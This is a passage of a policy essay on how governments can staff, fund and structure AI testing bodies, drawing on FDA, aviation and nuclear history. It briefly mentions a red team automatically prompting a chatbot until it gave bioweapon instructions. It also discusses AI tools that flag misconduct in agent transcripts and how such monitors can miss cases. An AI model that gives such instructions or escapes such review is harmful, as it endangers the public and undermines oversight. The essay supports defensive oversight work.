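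People who move between companies and government bring current knowledge that a career official would lack. They also bring conflicts of interest, because a tester who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Strict rules on shareholdings can therefore cost a recruit a fortune, and a long ban on joining a developer after leaving government would put off many applicants. A ban of a few months, and a rule that nobody tests a former employer's models, would remove much of the conflict and deter fewer applicants.

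Security clearance slows hiring further. Checks for American top-secret work often take more than half a year, and developers may release a new generation of models in that time. Applicants must also normally be US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers working in the country. Britain's AISI avoids part of this problem by doing some of its work outside the classified system, and an American leads its red team. The US process for assessing cyber capabilities is classified, so its testers cannot work outside that system.

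### Special hiring and pay

Governments could exempt a testing body from civil-service rules. LawAI suggests that Germany set up its institute as a state-owned company, as it did with its innovation agency SPRIND. A 2023 law lets SPRIND carry some of its money over from one year to the next and decide for itself to pay staff more than comparable federal employees when there are compelling reasons. The government would still own the institute, appoint its director and be able to give it instructions.

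The main objection to higher pay is that it may only redistribute a fixed supply of specialists, leaving fewer for universities and independent testers such as METR. It would also cause resentment among officials on ordinary salaries. But the cost is modest compared with that of training a frontier model. Paying 50 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but 3% of the cost of a $500 million training run.

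### Levies on developers

A levy would make the companies that create the risk pay for its supervision. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million from a single developer with $10 billion in revenue, enough to double CAISSI's budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates.

An agency funded by an industry may become reluctant to shrink that industry. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began charging drug companies fees and promised in return to meet review deadlines. It hired more reviewers and worked faster. In 2008, however, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA also renegotiates the fees with the industry every five years, which gives companies regular influence over its priorities. A legislature could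 avoid both problems by fixing an AI levy in law and attaching no deadlines to it.

### Independence by statute

A founding law would make a testing body harder to close or redirect. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to establish the American centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire.

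A body guaranteed by law may still lack the money to do its work, because Congress must approve its funding each year. To be independent, it would need a director with a fixed term, a duty to publish, and multiyear funding.

The main objection is that an independent body would have great influence over a major industry but answer to nobody whom voters can remove. Ministers might also not read its warnings if it is too distant from them. A compromise would be to protect the testers' findings from political interference while elected officials remain responsible for deciding how to respond.

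### Private verifiers under public oversight

Licensed companies could do much of the testing, the way accounting firms audit company finances. These companies can pay market salaries, and competition may encourage better methods. Scale AI, which wrote the chemistry test for CAISI, told FedScoop that it could easily do the same in other subjects while the government continued to make the policy decisions. Scale AI's first test came out 20 months after the partnership was announced, so outside help isn't always fast.

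Auditors may try to please whoever pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that better rules can make auditors' reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit than auditors chosen by the factories, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

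The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead have the largest developers hire their own verifiers, much as the factories did. Congress could change that by letting the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy. But random assignment would do little good if only two or three companies can do the work, and checking a sample of their work requires officials skilled enough to repeat it. The 737 MAX shows what can happen without such officials. American aviation officials delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand its new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

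The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. It accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers them manageable. Because the centres already exist, they could start sooner than a new market of verifiers, though they offer less competition.

### Small agencies with AI tools

AI could let a small agency do the work of a larger one. AISI's red team has already used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon.

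AI systems could also help officials review records. Suppose an agency has 10,000 transcripts of AI agents at work, 50 of which contain serious misconduct, and one official can read 20 a day. Reading them all would take the official 500 working days. If an AI system flags 500 transcripts and the official reads only those and a random 200 of the rest, the job takes 35 days.

However, officials may not notice when the tool fails. If it misses five of the 50 bad transcripts, the random check has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. If it misses half, the chance is still only about 41%. A developer's own model might also overlook the kind of misconduct that its successor commits. Agencies can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and by planting known cases of misconduct among the transcripts to measure how many the tools catch. AI can help a skilled team do more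 work, but agencies would still need experts to judge what the tools find.

### How long older regulators took

American drug regulation took more than half a century to reach its modern form. A 1906 law banned false labels but did not require companies to test medicines. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to get explicit approval before selling them.

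Thalidomide also shows why an agency needs skilled staff before a disaster. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe, and as a result few American children were harmed. Under the 1938 law, it would have gone on sale automatically if she had not objected in time. Kelsey had been at the agency for only about a month when she received the application, but she was a physician and pharmacologist, and as a student she had helped identify the poison of 1937. The FDA could hire someone with that experience in weeks, but Kelsey had taken more than 20 years to gain it.

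Aviation and nuclear power followed a similar pattern. Federal officials began certifying aircraft and pilots after a 1926 law, but Congress created today's aviation agency only in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both licensed and promoted private reactors. Congress moved safety regulation to a separate commission, which opened in 1975. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island exposed poor operator training and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the new commission had to reform its methods.

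These cases suggest that an agency with legal power and staff can still miss important dangers for years, and that Congress tends to act on a known weakness only after people have died. They do not prove that building competence has to take decades, because much of the delay was political, with legislators in each field waiting for disasters.

### Two fast exceptions

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, under pressure from the pandemic. The taskforce, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, hired people from industry and bought several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Less than eight months after setting it up, Britain became the first country to give a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial.

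But the taskforce chose and bought vaccines, while an experienced medicines regulator decided whether they were safe. British drug regulation dated back to a committee founded in 1963 because of thalidomide. Britain could move so fast partly because it had spent nearly 60 years building that expertise.

In April 2023 the UK government announced a £100 million AI taskforce modelled on its Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth became chair in June, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and by May 2024 the institute had published test results for five models. A government can therefore build a capable testing team in about a year if it has money, its leader's support and freedom to recruit. It took far longer to give anyone in Europe a legal right to test models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose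 models took effect more than five years later.

### What to build first

| Capacity | Rough time to build | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and outside contractors | Months | Money and purchasing rules |
| A small expert testing team | About a year | Pay and recruitment |
| New specialist tests | One to two years | Few people can write them |
| Legal rights to access and information | Two to five years | Legislation, rule-making and lawsuits |
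| Hundreds of trained examiners | Three to five years | Experienced staff to teach them |
| A record that earns public trust | A decade or more | Enough decisions for people to judge |

The times in the lower rows are estimates, but they suggest starting the slowest work early. Suppose a law takes 24 months and its detailed rules another 18, while recruiting staff takes 6 months, clearing them 8 and training them 24. Done one after another, these steps take 80 months. If the government recruits, clears and trains staff while the law and rules are in progress, the authority is ready in 42. Faster recruitment would not bring that date forward, because staffing takes only 38 months.

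Governments could begin by giving existing testers more money, computing power and freedom to set pay. Legislators could meanwhile start work on a right of access and a duty to report incidents, so that testers depend less on developers' goodwill. Licensed verifiers could follow once officials can check their work. A general power to approve or refuse models should come last, with a temporary emergency power until then.

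The number of people who can train newcomers limits how fast an agency can grow, however much money it has. If it starts with 20 expert testers and each can train one newcomer a year, it can double every year and reach 160 people in three years. If a quarter of the staff leave each year for better-paid jobs, it grows by only half each year and takes a little over five years to reach that size. Cutting departures to 10% shortens that to about three and a half years, so higher pay may do more good by keeping experienced testers than by attracting new ones.
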